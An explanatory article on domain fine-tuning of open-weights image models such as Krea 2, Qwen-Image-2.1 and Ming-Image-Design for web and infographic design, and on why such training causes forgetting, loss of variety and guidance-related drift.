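# Fine-tuning open-weights image models for web design and other domains, and what the models lose

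## What is a general image model, and how is it trained further?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. A generalist model is meant to handle any subject and style, from a portrait to a wiring diagram. Some developers keep their models private and sell access to them. Others release open-weights models, which means they publish the trained parameters (weights) so that anyone can download the model, run it and train it further, subject to its licence.

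Companies and hobbyists often want only one kind of picture. A firm that needs web pages can continue training a generalist model on only images of web pages paired with descriptions. This is called domain training, and it is one form of post-training, which covers all training after the main run on broad data. Domain training can make the model much better at drawing web pages, but it may also change how the model draws faces and landscapes, because the model uses the same weights for those. Checking for such changes means comparing the trained model with the starting model, the exact saved copy of the weights (checkpoint) from which domain training began.

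### The parts of a model

Three prominent open-weights releases of 2026 are Krea 2, from the American company Krea; Ideogram 4, from the Toronto company Ideogram; and Qwen-Image-2.1, from the Qwen team at Alibaba. Each has an image compressor, a text encoder and a denoising network. These parts are sometimes distributed separately. For example, Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF* contains only the denoising network, and the user has to supply the other two.

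The compressor, a variational autoencoder (VAE), shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and expands latents back into pixels. The rest of the model works only on latents. The best public figures are for Qwen-Image-2.0, the predecessor of 2.1. Alibaba launched it without downloadable weights, but the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes it. The 2.0 compressor shrinks each side of a picture by a factor of 16 and keeps 64 numbers per grid cell, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels goes from about 3.1 million numbers to 262,144. The first Qwen-Image compressor shrank each side by a factor of only 8. The two reconstruct photographs equally well, at 33.4 decibels (higher is closer to the original), but on text-heavy images the score fell from 36.6 with the first compressor to 32.8 with the 2.0 one. This matters for web pages, which contain small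 type, because training the denoising network cannot restore detail that the compressor fails to reproduce.

The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. All three 2026 models use a version of Qwen3-VL for this, a language model that also reads images. In Qwen-Image-2.0, the encoder stays frozen throughout training. If domain training also leaves it frozen, the word "portrait" reaches the denoising network as the same numbers before and after, so any change in what the model draws for that word comes from the denoising network.

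The denoising network generates the image, and developers usually quote its parameter count as the model's size. That count is 12 billion for Krea 2, 9.3 billion for Ideogram 4 and 7 billion for Qwen-Image-2.1.

Many products add a prompt expander, a language model that rewrites a short request as a long description. Ideogram 4 depends on one more than most because its developers trained it only on captions in JSON, a structured text format. Plain prompts work less well, according to the model card reproduced in Unsloth's *Ideogram 4*. A test of how domain training changed such a model therefore needs to use the same expander, or none, for the versions before and after training.

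### The training loss

Training teaches the denoising network to remove noise. The compressor turns a training picture into its latent x. The training program draws random noise ε of the same size and a random time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

z = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

At t = 0 the mixture z is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t grows, z moves along a straight line from x to ε, with velocity ε − x. The network sees z, t and the encoded caption c, and has to predict that velocity. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make this loss small:

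L(θ) = E ‖ v(z, t, c; θ) − (ε − x) ‖²

Here v is the network's prediction, the double bars and the square are the squared error summed over the whole grid, and E is the average over training pictures with their captions, noise draws and times. This is the rectified-flow version of flow matching. Lee, Millon and colleagues name it as the loss for their final model in *Krea 2 Technical Report*. Older diffusion models mix picture and noise on a different schedule and predict the noise ε. Fine-tuning on web pages uses the same formula, but the training pictures are all web pages, so the loss no longer includes errors on other kinds of picture.

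To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps back towards t = 0. Each step subtracts a little of the predicted velocity, so z becomes z − Δ·v, where Δ is the length of the step. The sampler needs many steps because the model is trained to minimise a squared error, which is smallest when the model predicts the average of all the possible answers. One full-length step from pure noise would land on the average of every picture that fits the prompt, which is a blur. Short steps narrow the possibilities gradually to a single picture. Krea recommends 52 steps for the undistilled version of Krea 2, and Hugging Face's *Ideogram 4* documentation gives 48 as the default. A different draw of starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so comparing pictures from several draws shows how varied a model's output is.

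Nearly all these models also use guidance, a sampling method that exaggerates the prompt's influence. At each step the sampler obtains one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and moves past the first, away from the second:

guided v = v(with prompt) + g·[v(with prompt) − v(without prompt)]

Setting g = 0 turns guidance off (in some software, the off setting is 1). Guidance requires a model that can also predict without a prompt, so the Qwen Team withheld the caption from a tenth of the training examples. Ideogram 4 has a separate network for the prediction without a prompt, so training only its main network on web pages changes the prediction with a prompt but not the one subtracted from it.

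### The stages of training

Developers apply the loss in several stages, on ever fewer and better pictures. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* has the numbers:

| | Pretraining | Continued pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 700,000 | 250,000 | about 10,000 |
| Resolution (pixels) | 256 to 512 | 512 to 2,048 | 512 to 2,048 |
| Images per step | 16,000 to 32,000 | 4,000 to 16,000 | 4,000 to 16,000 |
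| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |

Fine-tuning takes up about one percent of the training steps and uses a tenth of the original learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. The Qwen Team says it chose the low rate to sharpen detail while preserving the model's knowledge of the world. So the developers treat forgetting as a risk, even when the fine-tuning pictures come from many categories.

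Krea's pipeline has the same outline. Pretraining on billions of images teaches the model to match pictures to text and to draw coherent structure. For mid-training, the next stage, Lee and colleagues picked sources known to be good in particular visual domains. They also searched their captions for some five million subjects taken from Wikipedia and favoured images of the rare ones. In their experience, mid-training is typically the last stage at which a model can acquire broad domain coverage or the ability to render text, though they offer no experiment to support this. If this holds more widely, a team that wants legible web pages should check whether its starting model can already render text.

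After mid-training, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of the model, each on a small, hand-picked set of images from one visual domain, and merged the copies into a single generalist. They then applied preference tuning, first on pairs of images and then by reinforcement learning. An optional last stage, distillation, turns the result into a few-step model, which makes an image in a handful of denoising steps instead of dozens. The Qwen Team used distillation to cut 40 steps to 4 and judged the images visually comparable, based on side-by-side examples.

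### Which checkpoints developers publish

On June 22, 2026, Krea released models from two stages of its training pipeline. Krea 2 Raw comes from the end of mid-training, before fine-tuning and preference tuning. Krea 2 Turbo has been through post-training and distillation, and generates images in 8 steps with guidance off. Krea advises against making images with Raw directly, and recommends training on Raw and then running the result on Turbo. This can mislead anyone measuring the side effects of an added web-design component, because Turbo with the component differs from plain Raw in several ways unrelated to web design. A fair test compares the same model, either Raw or Turbo, with and without the component.

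Ideogram released Ideogram 4 on June 3, 2026, and has published no counterpart to Raw. The public files are also quantized, with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits to save memory. Full-precision weights go only to enterprise customers, according to Ideogram's *A frontier image model you can customize*. Rounded weights are awkward to train. The *Ideogram 4* page in the manual for DiffSynth-Studio, a training toolkit, lists training support for a 16-bit repackaging but not for the 8-bit original. If that repackaging derives from the public files, it carries their rounding errors, and the rounded model is the right starting model for a comparison.

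The weights of Qwen-Image-2.1, which generates and edits images, came out in September 2026. An 8-step Turbo version followed on October 11 (杨, 2026, *Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro 和 Turbo API 上线千问 AI 平台*).

All three licences restrict what businesses can do with the models. Krea (2026) allows modified versions, but companies with annual revenue of one million dollars or more need a separate agreement for commercial use, and everyone who deploys the model must filter its content. Ideogram's press release describes open weights "under a commercial license". Its more detailed licensing page limits the free download to non-commercial use, including non-commercial fine-tuning. Commercial use starts at $300 a month, and the right to fine-tune commercially depends on the final terms or an enterprise contract. Qwen-Image-2.1 has a licence named "qwen-research", whereas the first Qwen-Image had the permissive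 Apache 2.0 licence. *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images* also noted this change.

### Full fine-tuning, adapters and preference tuning

Full fine-tuning continues training with the loss above and updates every weight of the denoising network. It is the most flexible method and needs the most computing resources. For a 12-billion-parameter network, the weights at 16 bits take 24 gigabytes of memory and their gradients another 24. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages per weight, which add 96 gigabytes at 32 bits. The total is 144 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results. Training produces a complete new model, so undoing it requires the original file.

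An adapter is a small set of added weights, trained while the model's original weights stay frozen. The most common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The adapter file is small, and the user can adjust the adapter's strength or remove it, and removing it restores the starting model exactly. Krea distributes nine style adapters for Krea 2, and ComfyUI Wiki's *Krea 2* page lists their names, including "kidsdrawing", "rainywindow" and "vintagetarot". An adapter can still do harm while it is on, because it acts on every prompt, including prompts unrelated to its style.

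Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of finished images instead of examples to copy. In reinforcement learning, a reward model trained to imitate such judgements scores the model's own images, and training adjusts the weights to raise the scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of images, one preferred to the other. It raises the ratio between the model's likelihood of making the better image and its likelihood of making the worse one, relative to a reference copy of the model. This ratio can rise even when both images become less likely. If the better image becomes 20 percent less likely and the worse one 60 percent less likely, the ratio doubles. Lee and colleagues saw both likelihoods fall across different mixtures of preference data. Their model drifted from what it had learned in pretraining, which caused fine-grained artifacts, so they altered the DPO formula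 to restrain the drift. When they used reinforcement learning and rewarded only looks and fidelity to the prompt, the model could score well with images that had extra fingers or distorted text.

### Specialisation, forgetting and loss of variety

When people complain that a fine-tuned model has "become narrow", they may mean any of three things, only two of which are damage. An imaginary model trained on web pages and asked for portraits can serve as an example.

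Intended specialisation is the change the team wanted from the further training. For example, when asked for a portrait for the top banner of a law firm's site, the fine-tuned model puts the lawyer on the right and leaves uncluttered space on the left for a headline, whereas the starting model would have centred the face. The new picture suits its purpose better, but a test that counted every departure from the starting model as harm would give it a lower score.

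Forgetting is the loss of an ability that the starting model had. For example, a model fine-tuned on web designs might be asked for an oil portrait of an old fisherman, with no mention of a website, and return a smooth, badly formed face or a page layout with a grey box where the face should be. Generating the image again from new starting noise doesn't help. This counts as forgetting only if the starting model could paint a convincing fisherman.

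Loss of variety is easier to miss because each picture may be good. If asked twenty times for "a portrait of a woman", a fine-tuned model might produce twenty well-made portraits of much the same young woman, in three-quarter view against a pastel background. The starting model would have varied her age, the light and the pose. A reviewer who looks at one image per prompt won't notice the loss, and average quality scores may even rise.

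Variety can also disappear without any change to the image model. When Lee and colleagues trained Krea 2's prompt expander on rewards for image quality, it tended to produce prompts in one safe house style, a failure they call "diversity collapse". They added a reward for visual differences among the images made from a group of expanded prompts. Variety quickly fell again when they let the weight of that reward shrink too far, so they kept the reward on throughout training. A team that keeps getting similar images can check whether the prompt expander or the image model is the cause by holding the expanded prompt fixed and changing only the starting noise.

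## How are image models trained for web and graphic design?

People notice small errors in an image of a web page, such as a malformed letter or a box a few pixels lower than its neighbour, whereas a photograph of a forest still looks right if every branch is slightly out of place.

Small text is the hardest part. Browsers normally show body text at 16 pixels, so a typical letter is about 8 pixels wide. Qwen-Image-2.0, for example, compresses images by a factor of 16 per side, so one grid cell has to hold about two such letters. The training loss also gives small text little weight, because it adds up squared errors over the whole grid. A footnote 600 pixels long and 16 pixels high fills about 0.2 percent of a 2,048-by-2,048-pixel image. A model can get the footnote wrong and still reach a low loss, so developers have a reason to add training stages that score the text itself.

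Other requirements involve parts of the picture that are far apart. Product cards in a row need equal widths and aligned top edges. Headings have to be clearly larger than the text beneath them so that visitors know what to read first (designers call this hierarchy). Buttons at the top and bottom of a page should match in colour, corners and lettering, because visitors expect things that work the same way to look the same.

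Infographics make similar demands. In an announcement reprinted by 千龙网 as *SenseNova U1信息图增强版V2来了！小字更清晰、排版质感向专业设计师看齐* (2026), the Chinese AI company SenseTime said that earlier models blurred the letters in footnotes and axis labels until the strokes ran together. It said that crowded graphics also had blocks pressed against one another, with no clear path for readers to follow.

### From a picture to a working page

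Language models can write a web page directly as code. The browser sets the type and positions the blocks, so malformed letters and crooked boxes are rarely a problem. Links work, the layout can adapt to a phone, and the owner can change a price without redrawing anything. Working code does not guarantee visual quality, which UI-Bench (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) compares across ten products that build sites from a text description. Experts made more than 4,000 judgements between pairs of sites, using 300 sites made from 30 prompts.

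The main reason to draw the page first is how it looks. An image model composes the photograph, the lettering and the light as one picture, whereas code usually points to photographs that someone has to supply. Drafts are also cheap. The *Text to Image Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, lists a design model from Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, at $30 per 1,000 images, so twenty drafts of a home page cost 60 cents. UI-Bench doesn't show whether drawing first leads to a better finished page, because it ranks whole products.

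A language model that can read images turns the picture into code. It identifies the blocks, copies the text, estimates sizes and colours, and writes HTML and CSS to reproduce them. Faisal's *Ant Group Open-Sources Ming-Image-0.2-Design* (2026) reports that Ant supplies packaged instructions for this, called Ling UI Design. TechNode's *Ant Group opens weights for Ming image model targeting design work* (2026) reports that the image model can work with Ling-3.2-flash, one of Ant's language models, to produce interactive pages. The picture shows the page in only one state and at one width, so the language model has to make up the rest, such as the open menu and the phone layout. Photographs have no practical equivalent in code, so someone has to cut them out of the picture or recreate them as separate files.

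A layer model splits a finished design into transparent layers, so that a designer can move the headline without disturbing the photograph behind it. Each layer is an RGBA image, which stores an opacity value for every pixel alongside the red, green and blue. The model has to generate the part of the photograph hidden by the headline, because the finished design contains no information about it. The current version from inclusionAI, Ant's open-source AI lab, can also extract a single element when the user gives the coordinates of a box around it, according to the model card for *Ming-Image-0.2-Design-Layer*. It can also separate a drawn character into body parts and clothes for animation, in the order they overlap.

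Legibility matters less when the image is only a draft for code, because the language model retypes the words as text. It can copy a slightly misshapen letter correctly, but it has to guess at an illegible line. A poster or an infographic usually stays an image, so the image model has to render its text correctly.

### Ant Group's Ming-Image-Design

Ant released Ming-Image-0.1-Design and a layer model on September 23, 2026. Each has 6 billion parameters, according to 第一财经's *蚂蚁百灵正式开源Ming-Image-0.1-Design系列* (2026), and the design model turns a written request into an interface, an infographic or a poster. Ming-Image-0.2-Design followed on November 25, under the permissive MIT licence. Ant says the new version is better at complex composition, lighting and text.

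The figure of 6 billion weights covers only the denoising network. Local Model Watch's *「Ming-Image-0.2-Design」画像生成モデル* (2026) lists that network in version 0.2 at 12.3 gigabytes, or about 6 billion weights at 16 bits each. The multimodal language model supplied with it takes up another 34 gigabytes, or about 17 billion weights at the same precision. The whole download is about 53 gigabytes, and Ant tested it on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The recommended settings are 12 steps with guidance off, which suggests that Ant distilled the model, much as Krea did for Krea 2 Turbo.

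The recommended image sizes allow more pixels for small text. A page designed to be 1,440 pixels wide can be drawn 2,560 pixels wide, so a letter 8 pixels wide becomes about 14 pixels wide. But at that scale, an image of 2,560 by 1,440 pixels shows only the top 810 pixels of the original page. A longer page needs smaller type or several images that match each other.

Ant also recommends rewriting prompts with a language model and giving the image model structured descriptions in the style of Figma, a popular interface design program. Some of the layout skill may therefore come from the language model, which can choose the sections and wording before the image model starts.

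How Ant trained the model is unclear. Local Model Watch summarises the model card without naming a starting model, training data or training stages. Ant may have taken an existing general-purpose model and trained it further on designs, or it may have focused on design from early in training. Local Model Watch also notes that Ant gives a leaderboard position for version 0.2 but no detailed benchmark scores.

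That leaves the leaderboard as the evidence on general ability. Users see two images made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and choose one. Artificial Analysis turns these votes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the standard Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win a share of comparisons equal to

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Ming-Image-0.1-Design ranked first among open-weights models for UI/UX (interface) design as of September 22, according to Ant's own table. UI/UX design is one of nine subjects listed on Artificial Analysis' *UI/UX Design* page, along with others such as portraits, landscapes and fantasy scenes. A week later, the model had an overall rating of 996 on the general leaderboard, which placed it 46th among all models and seventh among open-weights models, although the gaps between it and most of its neighbours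 were within the margin of error. Qwen-Image-2.1, a general model of similar size, led the open-weights models at 1,035. That 39-point gap implies that voters would prefer Qwen's image to Ming's about 56 percent of the time.

Ant's model ranked first for interfaces and seventh overall, roughly as one would expect of a specialist. This gap is not evidence of forgetting, because the model Ant started from may have been no better at portraits. The two rankings are also a week apart and may not have included the same competing models.

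Ant says version 0.2 ranked first among all open-weights models as of November 25, this time across every subject. Faisal reports a rating of 1,095 from 4,936 comparisons, which put it 24th overall. Ant's claim is probably right, though Faisal lists FLUX.2 [max] and Qwen-Image-2.0 among the open models that version 0.2 overtook, and Artificial Analysis did not mark either as open in September. The lead was also recent, as MiniMax H3-Image was the top open-weights model on November 12, according to 爱范儿's *MiniMax H3-Image 发布后，登顶AA文生图、图像编辑开放权重双榜* (2026).

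The rating rose 99 points, from 996 in September to 1,095 in November, but the two ratings may not be on the same scale. A rating of 1,095 would have ranked 13th in September but ranked 24th in November, and the top rating rose from 1,195 to about 1,264. Either several stronger models had arrived or Artificial Analysis had changed the scale. The gap to the leader is a safer measure of improvement, and it shrank from 199 points to about 169.

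A design model's place at the top of a general ranking suggests that training for design doesn't have to ruin everything else. But three of the nine subjects (interfaces, typography and commercial images) are close to the model's speciality, and large wins there could make up for weak portraits in the overall rating. Ratings by subject would show whether that happened. To tell whether training was the cause, they would have to be compared with the starting model's ratings.

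### SenseTime's infographic model

SenseTime has disclosed more about its training. In July 2026 it released the weights of SenseNova-U1-8B-MoT-Infographic-V2, the second infographic version of its SenseNova U1 model.

SenseTime changed several stages of training. For mid-training and fine-tuning, it added better real and synthetic data, chosen to improve small text, crowded layouts and overall appearance. It also changed the balance between different kinds of infographic, and between infographics and other data. Training therefore still included other material as the model specialised, which may have protected its general ability. SenseTime gives no proportions and no comparison with a model trained on infographics alone, so the size of any effect is unknown.

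Next came DPO, the preference-tuning method that uses pairs of images. SenseTime based it on human taste and aimed to raise visual quality as a whole. It then applied GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes a group of images for one prompt and a reward function scores each of them. The usual formula compares each score r with the rest of its group:

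advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and images with a negative one less likely. SenseTime revised the reward to prevent dark backgrounds that nobody had asked for. Suppose a group contains four infographics with correct text, one of which has an unrequested black background. A reward for text alone gives all four the same score, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't discourage the black background. If the reward also penalises unrequested dark backgrounds, the scores might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. The image with the black background then has an advantage of about −1.7, so training makes images like it less likely.

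The dark backgrounds show that a specialised model can make designs that look wrong in its own domain, even when the words and charts are correct. SenseTime does not say what caused the tendency, or how common it was before and after the change.

A chart in SenseTime's announcement shows V2's results on five tests, and the text gives scores for three of them. BizGenEval covers business graphics, IGenBench covers infographics, and OneIG covers general image generation.

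| Test | First infographic version | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| BizGenEval, hard set | 46.6 | 50.3 |
| BizGenEval, easy set | 65.4 | 67.9 |
| IGenBench, individual checks passed | 69.5 | 71.4 |
| IGenBench, infographics passing every check | 17.0 | 18.3 |
| OneIG, English | about level with V2 | 55.4 |
| OneIG, Chinese | about level with V2 | 53.5 |

The gains are modest, at 1.3 to 3.7 points. More than four in five of V2's infographics on IGenBench still have at least one fault.

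SenseTime takes the OneIG result as a sign that V2 improved on infographics without an obvious sacrifice of general ability. That holds only relative to the earlier infographic model, which was already specialised. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the general U1 model scored 60 on OneIG and both infographic versions scored 55. V2 would look stable, although the earlier version had already lost five points. The general U1 model's score on the same test, under the same settings, would reveal such a loss, but the announcement compares V2's scores only with those of its infographic predecessor.

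OneIG also combines several abilities, and text rendering is one of them. Better lettering could therefore offset worse pictures in the total.

### DesignDiffusion

Wang, Bao and colleagues gave an unusually detailed account of the data for *DesignDiffusion*, an older research model presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. They collected images from Google Image Search with keywords such as "poster", "menu", "business card", "infographic" and "website mockup". They removed images smaller than 768 by 768 pixels, very long or narrow ones, those with a low aesthetic score, and those with more than 150 characters of text. This left about a million images for training and 5,000 more for testing.

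The 150-character limit on text matters for web design because most home pages contain far more. Any website mockups that passed the filter must have been sparse, perhaps a headline with a button and a few menu items. When Wang and colleagues later asked the model for a sign with more than 450 characters, it did not render the text accurately. It also failed on rare mathematical symbols, which the team attributed to their near absence from the training data.

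Wang and colleagues used LLaVA 1.6-34B, a language model that accepts images as input, to caption each picture and transcribe its text. Ordinary text-recognition software performed poorly on decorative lettering, and one program read "Happy Easter" as "Eagter". When a caption left out words from the picture, the team added them with a stock phrase such as "with words saying". The training captions therefore included the text the model had to draw, as far as LLaVA had read it correctly.

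After training on these pairs, Wang and colleagues applied a version of DPO that they call SP-DPO. They sorted generated images into better and worse ones by the accuracy of the text alone. The text improved on every measure they used, with fewer repeated words and malformed letters. But the model's FID on design images, which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, became slightly worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how they chose the better and worse images, and expect that judging image quality as well would help. They saw no loss of quality in their examples.

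The team also trained DesignDiffusion on AnyWord-3M, a public collection of three million images containing text, and compared it with AnyText, an earlier system for drawing text. Although DesignDiffusion went through the data only 1.7 times, compared with ten for AnyText, it got more text exactly right (69.2 percent against 65.9) and had a better FID (33.98 against 35.87, where lower is better). This suggests the method learns to draw text efficiently. The comparison provides little evidence about forgetting, because AnyText is a rival system and the test images all contain text.

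Wang and colleagues also show four images for each of five prompts and point out that styles and text positions differ. These examples are some evidence against a severe loss of variety, but they come with no measurement of variety and no matching set from the starting model.

### Why a web page needs general ability

Fine-tuning that weakens a model's ability to draw other subjects can also make it worse at web design, because web pages contain photographs and illustrations of people and almost anything a business sells. For example, a seafood company may want a picture of an old fisherman on its home page, which a fine-tuned model may no longer be able to paint.

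Design work includes a wide range of subjects. Sample captions from DesignDiffusion's training images describe a man in headphones looking at a tablet, a deer in the snow, angels above a winter forest and a stadium full of spectators. Ant recommends Ming-Image-0.2-Design for product pictures with realistic materials, and for scenes in which the structure, light and shadow have to be consistent. A model draws these subjects with the same weights whether or not they are part of a page, so if domain training makes it worse at drawing faces, the faces in a law firm's website banner will probably be worse too.

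Web pages contain many pictures, so training on them plausibly gives the model practice at drawing pictures, which would make its losses uneven. The model would keep practising common subjects such as laptops, plates of food and smiling office workers, but it could get worse at rare ones such as lathes and medieval maps without anyone noticing until a machine-tool maker or a museum asks for a site. A portrait 300 pixels wide covers about 19 grid cells from side to side in a compressor like that of Qwen-Image-2.0, and the face covers fewer. Practice at faces that small may also not preserve the ability to draw one across a full-width banner.

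SenseTime's announcement, Local Model Watch's summary of the Ming card and the DesignDiffusion supplement include no direct test of what the models lost in design training. Such a test would generate images of the same subjects with the starting model and the design model, once as ordinary pictures and once as part of a page. Without it, we can't tell from these accounts how much general ability the training removed, or how much of that loss affected the pages.

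A team can also avoid part of the problem by using the design model only for layout. Once the page is code, each photograph is a separate file that the unmodified general-purpose model can generate. The design model's fisherman is then only a placeholder, so a poorly drawn face matters little. But the new photograph may not match the light and colours of the page, and that match was a reason for drawing everything together. Replacing the picture is harder on a poster where the lettering overlaps it, though a layer model can separate the two.

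## Why does training on one domain change images of other things?

A model draws web pages and portraits with the same weights, so training it on web pages can also change its portraits. The loss in this training is computed only on web pages, so an update that improves them lowers the loss even if it makes portraits worse.

### A model with two weights

The effect already appears in a model with only two weights, w = (w₁, w₂). This model describes each prompt by two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂). The first is 1 if the prompt asks for a web page and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 for every prompt. A photo prompt is therefore (0, 1) and a web-page prompt is (1, 1). The output is a single number:

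w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The starting weights are (0, 1), so both prompts give an output of 1. That is correct for the photo, but the web page should give 3.

Any two weights that add up to 3 would fix the web page. Training raises both weights equally, because both affect the web-page output equally, and stops at (1, 2). This is also the smallest update that works. The web page now gives 1 + 2 = 3, but the photo gives 2 instead of 1.

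The weights (2, 1) would have fixed the web page without changing the photo. Training only on web pages leads to (1, 2) instead, because both pairs fit the web page equally well and (1, 2) is closer to the starting weights. Adding a single photo to the training set would make (2, 1) the better fit. Rehearsal uses this idea by mixing general images into domain training.

The drift in the photo's output follows from a short formula. If e is the error on the web page, the smallest update that removes it is e·x(page) / [x(page)·x(page)]. The photo's output then changes by

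drift = e × [x(page)·x(photo)] / [x(page)·x(page)]

The fraction measures the overlap between the two prompts. Here the error is 2 and the overlap is 1/2, so the drift is 1. If the web-page prompt were (1, 0), the overlap would be zero and the photo would not change. A starting model that already draws decent web pages has smaller errors to correct, so it should drift less.

A similar rule holds for one small training step in a real network, even though the network isn't linear in its weights. The overlap is then between gradients, which list how strongly each weight affects an output. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) derives the rule that a step on one input changes the output for another in proportion to the error and the overlap of the two gradients. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap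 Matrix* (2020) extends it to a whole training run by assuming that the gradients barely change. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) applies the one-step version to language models. Long fine-tuning can break the assumption of constant gradients, so the rule is better for explaining why drift happens than for predicting how large it will be.

Removing all overlap between prompts would also remove most of what makes training useful. In a lookup table with a separate weight for every prompt, training on one prompt would leave the output for every other prompt unchanged, so training on a bakery's home page would not improve images of a florist's.

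Two experiments on Stable Diffusion, an older open-weights model, fit this account. In *Assessing Open-World Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization* (2024), Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on five pictures of one thing, such as a lighthouse. Images for unrelated prompts changed, and images for closely related prompts changed more, as one would expect if related prompts overlap more. The team didn't measure the gradients.

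The other experiment tests whether the missing loss term matters. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025), the model learned five subjects one after another, beginning with a particular dog. As training went on, prompts for the dog increasingly produced whichever subject the model had learned last. When the model trained on all five subjects together, it could still generate the dog. Reversing the order gave a similar pattern of forgetting, so forgetting depended more on a subject's place in the sequence than on the subject itself.

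### How common words pick up the domain's look

Even when the text encoder is frozen, domain training can change how the denoising network responds to a common word such as "portrait", so that the word produces a narrower range of images.

Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) described this problem in image models in *DreamBooth*. To teach a model to draw one particular dog, they trained it on three to five photographs, each captioned "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare string of letters. They got the closest likenesses by training all layers, including the ones that respond to text, but the model slowly lost the ability to draw other dogs. They called this language drift, a term from research on language models. To counter it, they also trained the model on pictures of ordinary dogs that the starting model had generated.

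The cause resembles the tie between (1, 2) and (2, 1). The photographs don't show whether the dog's white paws belong to "[V]" or to "dog", so training changes the model's response to both. In web design, a caption might read "a bakery's home page with a portrait of the owner". If "portrait" appears only in captions like this, the model learns to associate the word with a small rectangular photograph beside text. A later request for a portrait of an old fisherman may then produce an image with a margin and a headline. The web design example is an inference from DreamBooth, which trained on single subjects, not web pages.

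Uniform captions plausibly make the drift worse. If every caption begins "a modern web page", no training example shows what a picture looks like without those words. Training can attach the flat colours and neat columns to the phrase, to any other word in the caption, or to weights that every prompt uses. In the two-weight model, a more distinctive prompt reduces the drift. If the web-page prompt is (3, 1) instead of (1, 1), the smallest update gives weights of (0.6, 1.2), and the photo drifts by only 0.2.

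Ruiz and colleagues found that leaving the word "dog" out of captions, or using the wrong noun, increased language drift. They chose rare strings for the captions because common words such as "special" already have meanings that the model has to unlearn. These results don't establish how uniform captions would affect training on thousands of varied web pages.

Fine-tuning can quickly damage what a model draws for common words. In *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025), researchers tried to protect the words "man" and "woman" during DreamBooth training by adding photographs from outside face collections. After only a few steps, the images had developed a purple tint and then the model could no longer draw "a man" or "a woman" properly. The researchers attributed the failure to the gap between the outside photographs and what the model would have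 drawn for those words.

Fine-tuning doesn't always cause language drift, though. *Personalized Text-to-Image Generation with Auto-Regressive Models* (2025) fine-tuned Lumina-mGPT, which builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. The model learned new subjects and still drew varied, unrelated examples when the prompt named only the general class.

### Dropped captions and guidance

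The model usually learns the no-prompt prediction used in guidance from training examples without captions, a method Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). These examples show many subjects during general training but only web pages during domain training, so the no-prompt prediction moves towards the average web page.

This shift affects every guided image, including portraits. Let p be the prediction with the prompt, u the prediction without it, and s the guidance strength, on the scale where 1 means off (s is g + 1 in the earlier formula). Then

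guided v = u + s·(p − u) = s·p + (1 − s)·u

Suppose domain training shifts the unprompted prediction u by an amount d and leaves the prompted prediction p unchanged. The guided prediction then changes by (1 − s)·d. At a guidance strength of 5, this is −4d, a shift four times as large in the opposite direction. If d points towards pale, flat backgrounds, guidance pushes the portrait towards dark, busy ones.

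In practice the prediction with the prompt usually shifts too, because it uses the same weights. If it shifts by a, the total change is s·a + (1 − s)·d. At a strength of 5, that gives very different results depending on the balance:

| Shift with the prompt | Shift without the prompt | Change in the guided prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | d | −4d |
| 0.5d | d | −1.5d |
| 0.8d | d | 0 |
| d | d | d |
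| d | 0 | 5d |

The last row could apply to Ideogram 4 if a team trains only its main network and not the separate no-prompt network. Guidance then multiplies any shift in the main network's portraits by the full guidance strength. All these figures are for a single step from the same noisy latent. Later steps start from a different latent, so the finished picture won't simply show four or five times the change.

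Several experiments confirm that using the fine-tuned model's no-prompt prediction can harm guided images. In *Domain Guidance*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an image model on seven narrow collections, including cars, birds and food, and removed the label from 10 percent of the examples. The car model had an FID (lower is better) of 6.57 with a label and 22.8 without one. When the team took the no-label prediction from the starting model instead, the average FID over the seven collections improved from 13.69 to 11.55.

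They also tried two style adapters for SDXL, a text-to-image model, at a guidance strength of 5. Turning the adapter off for only the no-prompt prediction raised the prompt-matching score from 27.23 to 35.24 for a chalkboard style, but only from 34.89 to 35.03 for a yarn style.

In *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models*, Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the same swap in models fine-tuned for other tasks, such as drawing an object from a new angle. The swap reduced oversaturation and shape distortion. It helped less with ControlNet and GLIGEN, two adapter-based methods whose no-prompt predictions had degraded less.

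Researchers disagree about why the no-prompt prediction goes wrong. *DogFit* (2025) explains the problem as underfitting, meaning that the model has learned too little about the new domain to predict well without a prompt. But when Zhong and colleagues trained a separate no-prompt model on the bird pictures for longer, the guided images got worse, which they attributed to forgetting and overfitting.

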